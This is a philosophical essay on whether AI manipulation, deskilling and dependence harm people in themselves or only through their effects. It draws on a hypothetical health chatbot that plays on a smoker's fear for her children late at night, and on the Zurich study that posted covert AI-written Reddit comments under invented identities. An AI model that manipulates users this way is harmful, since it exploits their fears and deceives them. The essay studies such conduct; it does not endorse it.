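# Intrinsic and instrumental harms of AI manipulation, deskilling and dependence

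## What it means for a harm to be intrinsic or instrumental

An intrinsic harm is bad for a person in itself, while an instrumental harm is bad for a person only because of what it leads to. The distinction appears in Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates argues that people who condemn the pleasures of food, drink and sex really object to the pain that comes afterwards. It matters for assessing AI systems because critics say these systems manipulate their users, deskill them and make them dependent. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it. Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task. Dependence is reliance on a system that a person could not give up without distress or a serious loss of function. An assessor who finds one of these effects has already found a harm if the effect is intrinsically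 harmful, but must still show that something bad came of it if the effect is only instrumentally harmful.

Suppose a woman in her forties smokes a pack a day and uses a health chatbot. Leaflets and risk figures have never persuaded her to quit. The chatbot's record of earlier conversations shows that she dreads leaving her children without a mother, so for two weeks it repeatedly sends her messages about that fear, mostly late in the evening when she is tired. She has some bad nights, then quits. A year later she breathes more easily, has more money and is glad she stopped. What, if anything, was bad for her? It may have been the bad nights, or that fear led her to quit when her own judgement should have. She may also now be unable to get through a craving without opening the app.

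### Bad in itself, and bad for what follows

Philosophers look for intrinsic value by asking why something is good until no further reason can be given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses the example of helping people in need. Helping is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it pleases them. Asked why their pleasure is good, most people can only answer that it just is. We can ask the same questions about bad things. The smoker lost sleep because of the messages, and this was bad because it left her feeling wretched the next day. Feeling wretched is bad for no further reason, so it was an intrinsic harm, while the lost sleep was an instrumental one.

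An instrumental harm adds no badness of its own. If A is bad only because it leads to B, and B only because it leads to C, then all the badness is in C, and things would be just as bad if A led to C directly. For example, if losing sleep is bad only because it makes someone miserable, then counting both the lost sleep and the misery counts the same harm twice.

The fear is harder to classify. It was unpleasant, so it was plausibly bad in itself, and it also led her both to lose sleep and to quit smoking. Philosophers differ over how to describe something with mixed effects. Some would call the fear instrumentally bad because of the lost sleep and instrumentally good because she quit. Others would call it only instrumentally good, since its effects were good on the whole. Still others would also count whatever it prevented, such as a cancer she will now not get. It seems safer for an assessor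 to name the good and bad effects separately, because a single net verdict obscures harms like the lost sleep.

Harm is also narrower than badness, because it concerns only what is bad *for someone*. If John is a villain, his good health is good for him, but one may still think it bad that he is healthy. G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) shaped the modern debate, thought that "good for me" could mean only that something is good and that I have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry replies that Moore assumes what he sets out to prove, that plain "good" is the only evaluative notion anyone needs. The dispute continues, with a revival of Moore's objection in 2021 and a response in 2025. But without some notion of "bad for", it is hard to see what a harm to the smoker could be.

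### Korsgaard's two distinctions

The word "intrinsic" has a second meaning that causes trouble. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, an essay that first appeared in 1983, separated two contrasts that philosophers often conflate:

- **Final and instrumental.** People value some things for their own sake, as ends, and others for the sake of something else, as means.
- **Intrinsic and extrinsic.** Some things have their value in themselves, through their own internal properties, and others get it from a relation to something else.

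Korsgaard complains, as Langton (2007) puts it, that moral philosophers got into a mess by missing the difference between two contrasts, intrinsic versus extrinsic value and final versus instrumental value. She gives the example of an enamelled frying pan. Its owner may value it for its own sake, but it has that value because of its role in her life, which is a relation and not a property of the metal. Shelly Kagan uses the example of the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) sets out the disputed claim that such cases support, that some final values are not intrinsic. An older view, which goes back to W. D. Ross, resists this claim. Ross would place the value in the *fact* that the pan plays that role, so that final and intrinsic value coincide again.

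The distinction matters in the smoker's case because manipulation is a relation. A second woman could have exactly the same state of mind but have reached it by reading an honest leaflet. Nobody manipulated her, although nothing inside her head is different. If "intrinsic" meant "in virtue of internal properties", manipulation could not make the smoker's state intrinsically worse, and the sceptic would be right by definition. The claim that needs an argument uses Korsgaard's *final* sense: manipulation is bad for its own sake and not for what it brings about. Most philosophers still call that idea "intrinsic", and "intrinsic harm" has that sense here.

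Korsgaard wrote that people value some things "for their own sakes under the condition of their usefulness", and gave luxurious instruments as an example. A navigator may value her skill in this way. She prizes it for itself, but perhaps she would not if ships had never needed navigators. Calling the skill an end in itself therefore leaves open whether it keeps its value once a machine has made it useless.

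### Bad as a part of something bad

Something can be bad derivatively without causing anything bad. Likewise, a medical result that indicates good health is good news without being a means to health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intrinsic value also mentions the relation of part to whole, which gives a third category, constitutive harm. A constitutive harm is bad as part of a larger bad rather than as its cause. For example, an hour of dread in the second week was part of the smoker's bad fortnight but did not cause it.

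Critics of manipulation often have this constitutive relation in mind, even when they talk about effects. On their view, the chatbot's bypassing of her judgement was part of her not being in control of her decision, rather than an earlier event that caused her to lose control. Because a cause can fail to have its effect, an assessor who alleges instrumental harm needs evidence that the effect occurred, while one who alleges constitutive harm needs evidence that the part was present and an argument that the whole is bad.

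That argument can fail. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, which he called the principle of organic unities. Malicious pleasure is the standard example, since it is bad even though it contains pleasure. The reverse may hold for the smoker, whose fortnight of fear might be a bad part of a good episode in her life. A blog post, *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), adds the question of whether a thing is of ultimate concern or contributes value to something larger. Someone can think manipulation bad for its own sake without treating freedom from it as the ultimate object of concern. That object may instead be the person whose life the manipulation makes worse.

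### Direct and indirect harm

People often write "direct" when they mean "intrinsic". "Direct" describes the causal path from the AI system to the person. A direct harm reaches her without further events or other people's choices in between, and an indirect harm reaches her only through them. Whether a harm is intrinsic depends on why it is bad once it has reached her. Direct harms can be intrinsic or instrumental, and so can indirect harms.

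| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic** | The smoker feels dread as she reads the chatbot's messages. | A man has a chatbot write threats and sends them to his former wife, who is terrified. |
| **Instrumental** | An AI agent with access to a customer's bank account pays a bill twice, and she has less money. | A firm buys an AI system, a manager then cuts a clerk's hours, and the clerk has less money. |

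The harm in the lower left cell can be both direct and instrumental because the two words describe different parts of the causal chain. "Direct" means that nothing comes between the agent's action and the drop in the customer's balance. The harm is also instrumental, since having less money harms her only by limiting what she can buy.

Assessors are more likely to get the upper right cell wrong. Because the former wife's terror depends on a man's decision to send the messages, an assessor may file it under "downstream effects". That correctly describes the causal path, and the man's choice affects who is responsible, but the terror is as bad in itself as if the chatbot had sent the threats unprompted.

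Whether a harm counts as direct also depends partly on how finely one divides events. The chatbot's messages can be described as harming the smoker directly, or as causing a belief that caused a fear. An assessor has to choose one level of detail and use it consistently.

### Process and outcome

Writers on AI persuasion also distinguish between process harms and outcome harms. They locate a process harm in how a system influenced someone, whether or not the influence succeeded. An outcome harm results from the belief or action that the influence produced. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, argue that existing mitigations mainly address outcomes. Their paper concentrates on the process.

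Their examples show that the two kinds of harm can occur together or separately. An AI system might manipulate a person into believing that they have no friends, and the person might then self-harm, so a bad process leads to a bad outcome. Rational persuasion can also end badly, as when someone follows sound advice to feed a child a nutritious meal and nobody knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. In the smoker example, the process is suspect but the outcome is good.

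The distinction between process and outcome harms is different from the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental harms. For example, the pain of self-harm is an outcome, but it is also bad in itself. Someone who says that a process is harmful regardless of its results is usually claiming that the harm is intrinsic or constitutive, and that claim needs a defence.

El-Sayed and colleagues define an output as manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to lead readers to form, strengthen or change a behavior, belief or preference. It must do so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (the mental shortcuts people use to decide) or by misrepresenting information. And it must do so in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of readers' decision-making. Because these effects need only be likely, an output can meet all three conditions and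 persuade nobody.

The definition also doesn't require manipulation to be intentional or covert, as many philosophers do. Daniel Susser and co-authors include both requirements in a definition that El-Sayed and colleagues quote. Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples to the requirement that manipulation be covert. Omitting intention is convenient when the manipulator is a language model, because nobody then has to settle whether the model intends anything.

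The smoker's chatbot seems to manipulate her, but her fear alone doesn't show this. Good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account, and if the chatbot had frightened her by giving her accurate odds for a woman of her age, that would have been rational persuasion. Instead, it targeted her most painful thought at the hour when she was least able to examine it. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby distinguishes influence that *bypasses* reason, below a person's awareness, from influence that *counters* reason by setting off emotions the person knows she has. The smoker's case seems to be the countering kind. Real exchanges will often mix rational persuasion with manipulation. For example, the fitness coach in El-Sayed and colleagues cites the scientific evidence for exercise and also shames a client about her body.

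Deskilling concerns what a person can do, while dependence concerns how well she copes without something. People confuse the two because they can occur together. A translator may keep all her skills and still panic when her software is down, and a driver may never have learned to read a map and not care. The smoker is deskilled, in the "failure to acquire" sense, if the app's prompts are the reason she never learns to ride out a craving by herself. She is dependent if losing the app would send her into distress or back to cigarettes. Neither condition is bad by definition. People would call diabetes a harm, but few would call a diabetic's dependence on insulin one.

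### Harm and wrong

A wrong is a breach of what one party owes another, and it need not leave the victim worse off. The standard illustration is Arthur Ripstein's trespasser, who lets himself into your house while you are out, takes a nap, and goes without damaging anything or leaving a trace. You never find out, and your life seems to go exactly as it would have otherwise, but he still wronged you by entering without your permission.

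John Stuart Mill's harm principle permits the state to restrict a person's conduct only to prevent harm to others. In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein (2006) objects that, on a narrow reading, the principle doesn't cover some familiar wrongs that most liberals would want the law to prohibit, such as trespassing in someone's home without doing any damage. He proposes replacing it with a "sovereignty principle" based on each person's independence. A defender of Mill can reply that the trespasser does set back an interest, namely your interest in deciding who enters your home. But this reply stretches "harm" to cover any loss of control, so we can no longer infer from the fact that you were harmed that your life went worse. The later *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, published in *Legal Theory*, rejects both harm and sovereignty as tests of what the state may criminalise, while granting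 that each captures part of the truth.

Like the homeowner, the smoker may have been wronged without being harmed. Someone who thinks the chatbot's developer owed her an honest appeal to her judgement can consistently say that the developer wronged her and that the episode did her only good. Showing that the developer wronged her is therefore not enough to show that it harmed her.

The literature on AI persuasion blurs the difference between wronging a person and harming her. El-Sayed and colleagues start from the common view that manipulation is a *pro tanto* wrong because it fails to respect a person's autonomy, and they conclude that on many accounts some harm is inherent in the process. The premise concerns what others owe the person, while the conclusion concerns how her life goes. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that failing to respect her autonomy makes her life worse.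 That premise may be true, but it needs an argument. They also gloss "*pro tanto* wrong" as "a wrong in and of itself", but *pro tanto* means that something counts against an act to some extent, though other considerations may outweigh it. Instrumental considerations can be *pro tanto* too. For example, a drug's side effects count against taking it, but its benefits may outweigh them.

### Three theories of what is good for a person

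Whether the further premise is true depends on what makes a life go well or badly for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups.

**Hedonism** identifies well-being with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures and pains by duration and intensity, and Mill added quality, so that reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of animal comfort. For a hedonist, manipulation, deskilling and dependence can never be bad in themselves. The smoker's dread was bad, and so would be any misery on the day the app shut down, but how she came to quit does not matter in itself. Similarly, a hedonist would say that a person who loses a skill, never notices and enjoys life as much as before is no worse off. On Mill's version, losing a skill may close off a higher pleasure, but the harm would still be the lost pleasure. The usual objection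 to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would supply any experiences one liked while nothing in them was real. Hedonists reply by questioning how far anyone should trust the intuition against plugging in, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being warns against dismissing their view after a quick look at that one case.

**Desire theories** hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. What she wants must actually happen, whether or not she feels satisfied, so something can be bad for her without her knowledge. If the smoker wants to make up her own mind about her health, the manipulation was bad for her as a frustration of that desire, even if she never learns of it. If she has no such desire, it was not bad for her in this way. The details of the theory matter most for dependence. Derek Parfit imagined a drug,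 free and always available, that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for it each morning and causes severe suffering if one abstains. A theory that only adds up satisfied desires implies that addiction to this drug improves a life, and it has much the same implication for an app that creates a nightly need and then meets it. Many desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the wish not to be someone who needs the app. Deskilling raises a related difficulty, because someone who never acquired a skill may not know what to want, just as a boy brought up in a monastery may want to stay a monk only because he has no conception of working as a cook or a gardener. Theorists answer by asking what people would want if they had full information. Manipulation is a further difficulty because it can change the desires by which the theory judges harm,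 and the smoker is now glad about everything that happened.

**Objective list theories** name things that are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, such as knowledge and friendship. Some theorists, such as James Griffin and Connie Rosati, also list autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. If autonomy is on the list, manipulation can be bad for the smoker in itself, though the benefit of better lungs may easily outweigh that harm. Deskilling is an intrinsic harm if the lost ability was part of something listed, such as understanding or achievement. Perfectionists, who hold that things are good for people because they perfect human nature, would count losing the capacity to weigh evidence as an intrinsic harm, but probably not losing the ability to fold a road map. Dependence has the weakest claim of the three to be an intrinsic harm.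 The lists rarely include independence from tools, and they usually include friendship, which involves depending on each other. An argument that dependence is intrinsically harmful therefore has to appeal to autonomy or some other listed item.

Critics call such lists élitist because they count things as good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. One response is a hybrid theory, on which a listed good benefits a person only if it also pleases her or satisfies a desire. On that view, losing an ability she never enjoyed or wanted does not harm the smoker.

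A sceptic may object that putting autonomy on a list merely restates the claim that manipulation is bad in itself. The objection is partly right, because the list gives the claim a place in a theory but no independent support, which has to come from judgements about cases. The other theories also depend on judgement. A hedonist, for example, has only reflective judgement to show that nothing besides pleasure and pain counts.

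Philosophers have also written far more about what is good for people than about what is bad for them. If autonomy is good in itself, the smoker's two weeks may have contained something bad, or only less of a good than they could have, and we can't tell which from a list of goods. The doubt is stronger when deskilling means never learning a skill, because the person still has everything she had before.

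## Does manipulation harm a person in itself?

If autonomy is part of a good life, there is a short argument that the chatbot harmed the smoker whether or not anything bad came of its messages:

1. Manipulation moves a person by some means other than engaging her reasoning.
2. A choice she comes to in that way is less her own than one she reasons her way to.
3. Making her own choices is part of what makes her life go well, and not just a means to other good things.
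4. So manipulation makes her life go worse in that respect, even if nothing else follows from it.

The conclusion leaves open how large the harm was and whether the benefits of quitting outweighed it. A hedonist will reject step 3, and someone who accepts it may still doubt the first two steps.

The philosopher Sarah Buss disputes step 2, arguing that a manipulator doesn't take away the target's choice and usually relies on the target making one. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would refuse all manipulation, since courtship is full of it and may even need it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) offers the reply that someone who acts on false information or under pressure is less able to achieve the ends she has chosen, which is a loss of autonomy in one sense of the word. But if that is the only loss, a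 manipulated person who achieves her ends anyway seems to have lost little. The case for intrinsic harm needs a stricter idea of autonomy, one that includes how she came to act as well as whether she achieved her ends.

Manipulation can also increase a person's autonomy over time. In a hypothetical example from the same entry, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up careers and makes her better at examining her own views. A defender of the four steps can say that the student lost some autonomy when she enrolled and gained more afterwards. That seems right, but it means the harm was brief, and an assessor would have to say which period a finding of lost autonomy covers.

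### What counts as manipulation

Whether step 1 is true depends on the definition of manipulation. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The smoker's fear of leaving her children without a mother suits her situation, since she smokes a pack a day. If there was a fault, it was that the fear took up too much of her attention late at night.

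Nagging is a problem for this account, because a teenager who nags for a phone need not put anything false into a parent's head. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover such cases. He now holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that giving in to pressure against one's better judgement is also a mistake. He adds that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. This gives the four-step argument only limited support, since many mistakes are bad only because of their consequences, as when someone gets a bus time wrong and misses the bus.

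Noggle's 1996 definition of manipulation requires an attempt, so a language model that attempts nothing does not manipulate anyone, though a developer who builds it to mislead people does manipulate them. The user's false belief is the same either way. If the harm is the faulty mental state itself, a system without intentions can cause that harm without manipulating anyone.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The smoker read every message, but she may not have known how the chatbot chose their subject and timing. This account fits step 1 well, because people can't weigh an influence they don't know about. It also makes an experiment that Cass Sunstein recounts in *Manipulation* a hard case for the four-step argument. In 2012, Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds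 of 689,003 users for a week. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative posts. If their posts reflected their mood, the hidden influence cheered them up, yet the four steps imply that it still harmed them.

Critics object that manipulation can be open, as with guilt trips and peer pressure. The account also oddly implies that AI developers could end the manipulation by explaining how the messages work, even if users stayed just as frightened. Susser and his co-authors also require intention, so a system that has none can hide its influence without manipulating anyone, unless somebody behind it intends that influence.

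In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) drops both requirements. On his "indifference view", manipulation is influence directed at a goal by means that weren't chosen to reveal reasons to the target. A system can have a function without having intentions, so it can manipulate. His example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which works to keep people watching and offers extremist videos regardless of whether viewers have any reason to watch them.

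Klenk also discusses a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she expects the arguments to win her the election. On his view, she is still manipulating them. But if the arguments are good, the voters have reasoned well to their conclusion, and it is hard to see how the process was bad for them. Step 1 fails in this case. The account that extends most easily to AI therefore gives the least support to the claim that manipulation is intrinsically harmful. Klenk acknowledges that it may also classify too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

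Four other philosophers, Jessica Pepp and her co-authors, try to explain manipulation without requiring intention, while keeping the link to reasoning. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a blog post based on their work, describes a hypothetical Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest interesting videos. Without anyone intending it, the algorithm learns to show propaganda for insurrection alongside gun advertisements, because both people who are drawn to the videos and people who are repelled by them keep watching. But an influence can bypass reason without being manipulation. When Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, he is overwhelmed by a desire to get drunk, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him. The post therefore requires that the feature bypassing people's reasoning be there partly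 because it tends to do so, which rules out the stranger's face but still counts the propaganda.

This looks like the best available definition for an assessor who wants to argue that AI manipulation is intrinsically harmful. But the case of Daniel raises a difficulty for the four-step argument itself. The stranger's face bypassed Daniel's reasoning at least as thoroughly as the videos bypassed anyone's. If being moved in that way makes a life go worse, Daniel suffered the same harm with no manipulator involved. A defender of the argument can answer that being steered by someone else is worse for a person than being moved by chance, so the harm lies in the relation between the person and whoever steers them. But that answer requires someone to do the steering, and if the chatbot has no intentions and its developer foresaw nothing, it is unclear who steered the smoker.

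### From a wrong to a harm in the process

El-Sayed and colleagues infer that the process of manipulation is itself harmful because it fails to respect a person's autonomy. This inference needs a further premise, and which premise it needs depends on what "fails to respect" means.

It might mean that the manipulator's conduct *disregards* her autonomy, treating her judgement as an obstacle to get around, or that the effect on her is to *diminish* her autonomy, leaving her less in control of her choice. If she deletes a manipulative message unread, the sender has disregarded her autonomy but not diminished it. The harm follows from step 3 if her autonomy is diminished. If it is only disregarded, the harm follows only if disregard is bad for a person in itself, even when it has no effect on her. Some people may believe that, but it is a much stronger claim.

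El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation points towards the second meaning, since it requires a likely loss to the person's decision-making. They list harm to autonomy or "cognitive integrity" as a process harm of manipulation, and list no process harm for rational persuasion. This difference comes almost entirely from their definitions. They classify a sound argument in technical language that the listener can't follow as manipulation masked as rational persuasion, so even this apparent exception doesn't count as a process harm of rational persuasion.

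If manipulation involves process harm by definition, no experiment could show otherwise. An experiment could only show whether a particular output is manipulative, so the dispute becomes about that. Someone who thinks the smoker came to no harm will say that the chatbot didn't manipulate her, or will accept that she suffered "process harm" but ask whether it was bad for her. The definition doesn't settle this, just as defining "sleep harm" as any hour spent awake after midnight wouldn't show that staying up late is bad for people.

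Because the loss need only be likely, a person can receive a manipulative output and risk harm without being harmed.

Little of this undermines the practical case for studying the process of manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give five reasons: long, reciprocal conversations make subtle manipulation easier; people agree more about process harms than about some outcome harms; the process is easier to act on because outcomes have many causes; manipulated people are likely to make worse choices; and technology companies have mostly concentrated on outcomes. The point about worse choices is openly instrumental. Agreement about process harms would bear on intrinsic harm only if people agreed that manipulation harms its target, not merely that it is objectionable. A developer could accept the other reasons while believing that manipulation is bad only because of its results.

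### Bad for its results, or wrong without harm

Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, a chapter of the same book, gives the welfarist case against manipulation, which rests on its effects on people's well-being. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so a manipulator replaces the chooser's decision with that of someone who probably lacks critical information. Sunstein made a related argument in an earlier paper, summarised in The Living Library's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, adding that manipulated choices may serve the manipulator's welfare instead of the chooser's, and that a welfarist can see the norm against manipulation as a kind of heuristic. He accepts that the norm has exceptions, and says in the book that a manipulative act might be good, as when a doctor manipulates a patient to reduce a serious health risk.

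Sunstein also holds, on Kantian grounds, that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. He thinks Kantians and welfarists should both conclude that manipulation is wrong, though for very different reasons. Neither reason is a claim of intrinsic harm, because the welfarist one is instrumental and the Kantian one is about how people should treat each other. The claim that manipulation "deprives people of agency" comes closest, since someone who counts autonomy as part of well-being could read it as describing a harm, but Sunstein presents it as a reason to call manipulation morally wrong.

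How well the welfarist argument applies to AI depends on how much information a system has about its user and whose interests it serves. The smoker's chatbot may predict better than she can which thought will make her quit, but it is less likely to predict how much a fortnight of dread matters to her. As systems gather more information about their users, the argument from the manipulator's ignorance gets weaker, but a company that earns money from an app still has a reason to keep people needing it. If a system had full information about a user's interests and served them perfectly, a pure welfarist would have no objection to its manipulating her, except perhaps that a general permission to manipulate would be open to abuse.

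Most philosophers would still object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. This counts against a purely welfarist account of the wrong, but it isn't evidence of an intrinsic harm, because an act can wrong someone without harming her, as Ripstein's trespasser does. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator uses a person's capacity to act for reasons to serve the manipulator's own ends. He thinks this is true even when the manipulator's end is the person's own good, and his explanation of the wrong doesn't require the person's life to go worse.

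Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that nothing is wrong with manipulation as such. On her view, wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some other right. The smoker's complaint might then be that the developer used her private conversations for a purpose she never agreed to. Gibert has to identify such a right, and give an independent reason to believe in it, for every clear case of wrongful manipulation. That seems easy for lies and misused data, but it is harder for a guilt trip that uses only true statements.

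Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He counts many small kindnesses that make social life easier as manipulation, such as using non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities at a party. If his definition is right, the four-step argument implies that a tactful host harms the shy guests she reassures. A defender of the argument would do better to reject this broad definition than to accept that result.

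### Helpful nudges and failed attempts

A nudge is a deliberate, non-coercive influence that steers people towards better choices. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. A surgeon might use the first wording because she correctly believes that the operation is best for her patient. A welfarist would see no harm in this, but the four-step argument implies a small one, because the patient's choice depended partly on the wording when it should have depended on the patient's own reasoning.

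Defenders of nudges reply that the surgeon has to present the figures in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded train who shoves a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Some jostling was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the shove. This is a good point about the surgeon's conduct, but it has less bearing on harm to the patient, who would have had the same thoughts and made the same choice if the surgeon had used that wording out of habit.

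Organ-donation defaults are more complicated because the benefit goes to other people. Under an opt-out rule, the state treats adults as willing to donate after death unless they have registered an objection. One of Sunstein's test cases has the same structure. In it, a city supplies clean energy by default and customers can opt out to save money. Accounts of manipulation differ on such rules. An opt-out law is public, so it is not hidden influence if people can easily learn of it. On Noggle's account, it is manipulative only if officials are trying to exploit a mistake, such as people's failure to act on their own objections. On Klenk's account, it would probably be manipulative if officials chose the default because it works. El-Sayed and colleagues list default rules among the mechanisms of AI persuasion, although that alone doesn't make a default manipulative under their definition.

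Two people might both fail to opt out, though one would gladly have agreed to donate if asked and the other objects but never gets round to registering her objection. If the default bypassed both people's reasoning, the four-step argument implies that both suffered the same intrinsic harm, which is hard to believe of the willing donor. On a desire theory, only the objector is harmed, because the state may override her wishes about her own body. This seems closer to what people fear from such laws. A defender of intrinsic harm can insist that the willing donor lost something too, but would probably have to concede that it was very little.

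Failed attempts complicate the idea that a process can be harmful whether or not it succeeds. If the smoker had deleted every message unread, the chatbot would have tried to influence her, but no process would have taken place in her mind, so her autonomy would have been untouched. If she had read them all, lain awake for a fortnight unable to think about anything else, and gone on smoking, the manipulation would have failed but still distorted her thinking. An assessor who counts "attempts" should separate these cases, because at most the second involves an intrinsic harm to autonomy.

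A recent field experiment comes close to a real failed attempt at manipulation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

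The covert chatbot is a clear candidate for manipulation on the hidden-influence account. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition covers only outputs likely to shape, reinforce or change what people think or do, so messages that affect almost nobody in eight weeks may not qualify. The same chatbot could therefore involve a process harm on one definition but not the other, with no difference in its users' lives. The average effect is small, but the chatbot could still have affected a few people a good deal.

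### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind or significantly challenges their view, they award its writer a "delta". *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-generated replies there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, without disclosing that the replies were AI-generated. The technology site The Decoder counts 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, about one delta for every thirteen comments.

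Some of the accounts had invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the team also used a second language model to infer the original posters' gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their posting history. The team then gave these attributes to the model that wrote the replies. The researchers checked each comment by hand for harmful content. They said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible.

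The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers and told their members in April 2025. They called it "psychological manipulation", complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's response that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal" and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate to their importance. The moderators said that the faculty's ethics commission had investigated and that the lead researcher had received a formal warning. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study as low-risk and important.

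Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university then told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). SWI swissinfo.ch reported that the university also said the ethics committee intended to review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

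The university gave trauma as its example of a risk, and trauma is an outcome. If the university was right and no user suffered any measurable injury before April, did the moderators still have grounds for complaint?

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, said the experiment did cause harm and cited the reaction on the forum as evidence. The distress was presumably real, but people felt it after learning what the researchers had done, because they thought the researchers had mistreated them. Their distress can't be what made the treatment wrong. If it were, the researchers could have avoided any wrong by keeping the experiment secret forever.

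Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum itself, because members who suspect that they are arguing with bots may stop arguing in good faith. *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) gives a general reason to take this seriously, arguing that objections to using AI to shape behaviour are stronger when they concern social structures, such as who holds power and knowledge, than when they concern only what one party does to another. Even if each user lost almost nothing, the forum could lose the trust it depends on. That would be an instrumental harm. It is plausible, but the moderators' complaint didn't depend on this prediction coming true.

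The four-step argument explains more. The researchers intended to change people's views and hid how they were doing it. A reader who gave extra weight to a comment because a rape survivor seemed to have written it held a false belief about the evidence. That looks like manipulation on both Noggle's account and the hidden-influence account. But people had come to the forum to hear arguments, and some may have changed their minds because the arguments were good. We can't tell from a delta which happened. Later evidence makes good arguments a more plausible explanation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) traced AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders largely to how quickly it supplies large amounts of information.

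The moderators objected that the researchers hadn't asked first and had actively manipulated members instead of observing data. They contrasted the study with work by OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, and said they were happy to help researchers who approached them in advance. Their objections fit the view that the experiment wronged people. Deceiving members without their consent wrongs them whether or not a comment changes anyone's mind, so this view covers the comments that earned no delta as well as the 137 that did. An intrinsic harm to autonomy would affect only readers whose thinking was swayed by a survivor or counsellor who didn't exist, and we can't tell from the deltas how many there were.

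## Do lost skills and dependence harm a person in themselves?

A navigator who switches to GPS may forget how to find her position from the stars. Nobody has manipulated her, and her ship still reaches port. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill therefore disempowers her only if the skill was integral to perceiving accurately, judging authentically or acting on her values.

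This view treats skills as means to an end. Sharma and colleagues say that their definition of disempowerment concerns outcomes, not capacities. In their example, someone who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI system to draft his public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates his position, the exchange has disempowered him, even though he could have written an accurate one himself. By the same definition, losing the ability to write such comments would not disempower him if the system always expressed his position correctly.

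Whether a skill is integral depends on what can replace it. Before GPS, a navigator who couldn't read the stars would have had false beliefs about where she was, so the skill was integral to accurate perception. GPS can now replace the skill, but it would become integral again if someone jammed the signal. Sharma and colleagues treat value judgements differently, because they hold that each person has to discover her own values. On their view, a system that substitutes its judgements for hers risks disempowering her even if its developers mean well.

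Disempowerment is also distinct from harm. Sharma and colleagues chose their three conditions because failing any of them can lead people to act in ways they later regret, which is an instrumental reason. Someone who thinks accurate beliefs or authentic choices are good in themselves could use the same conditions to look for intrinsic harms, but would need a theory of well-being on which having such beliefs or making such choices is itself good for a person.

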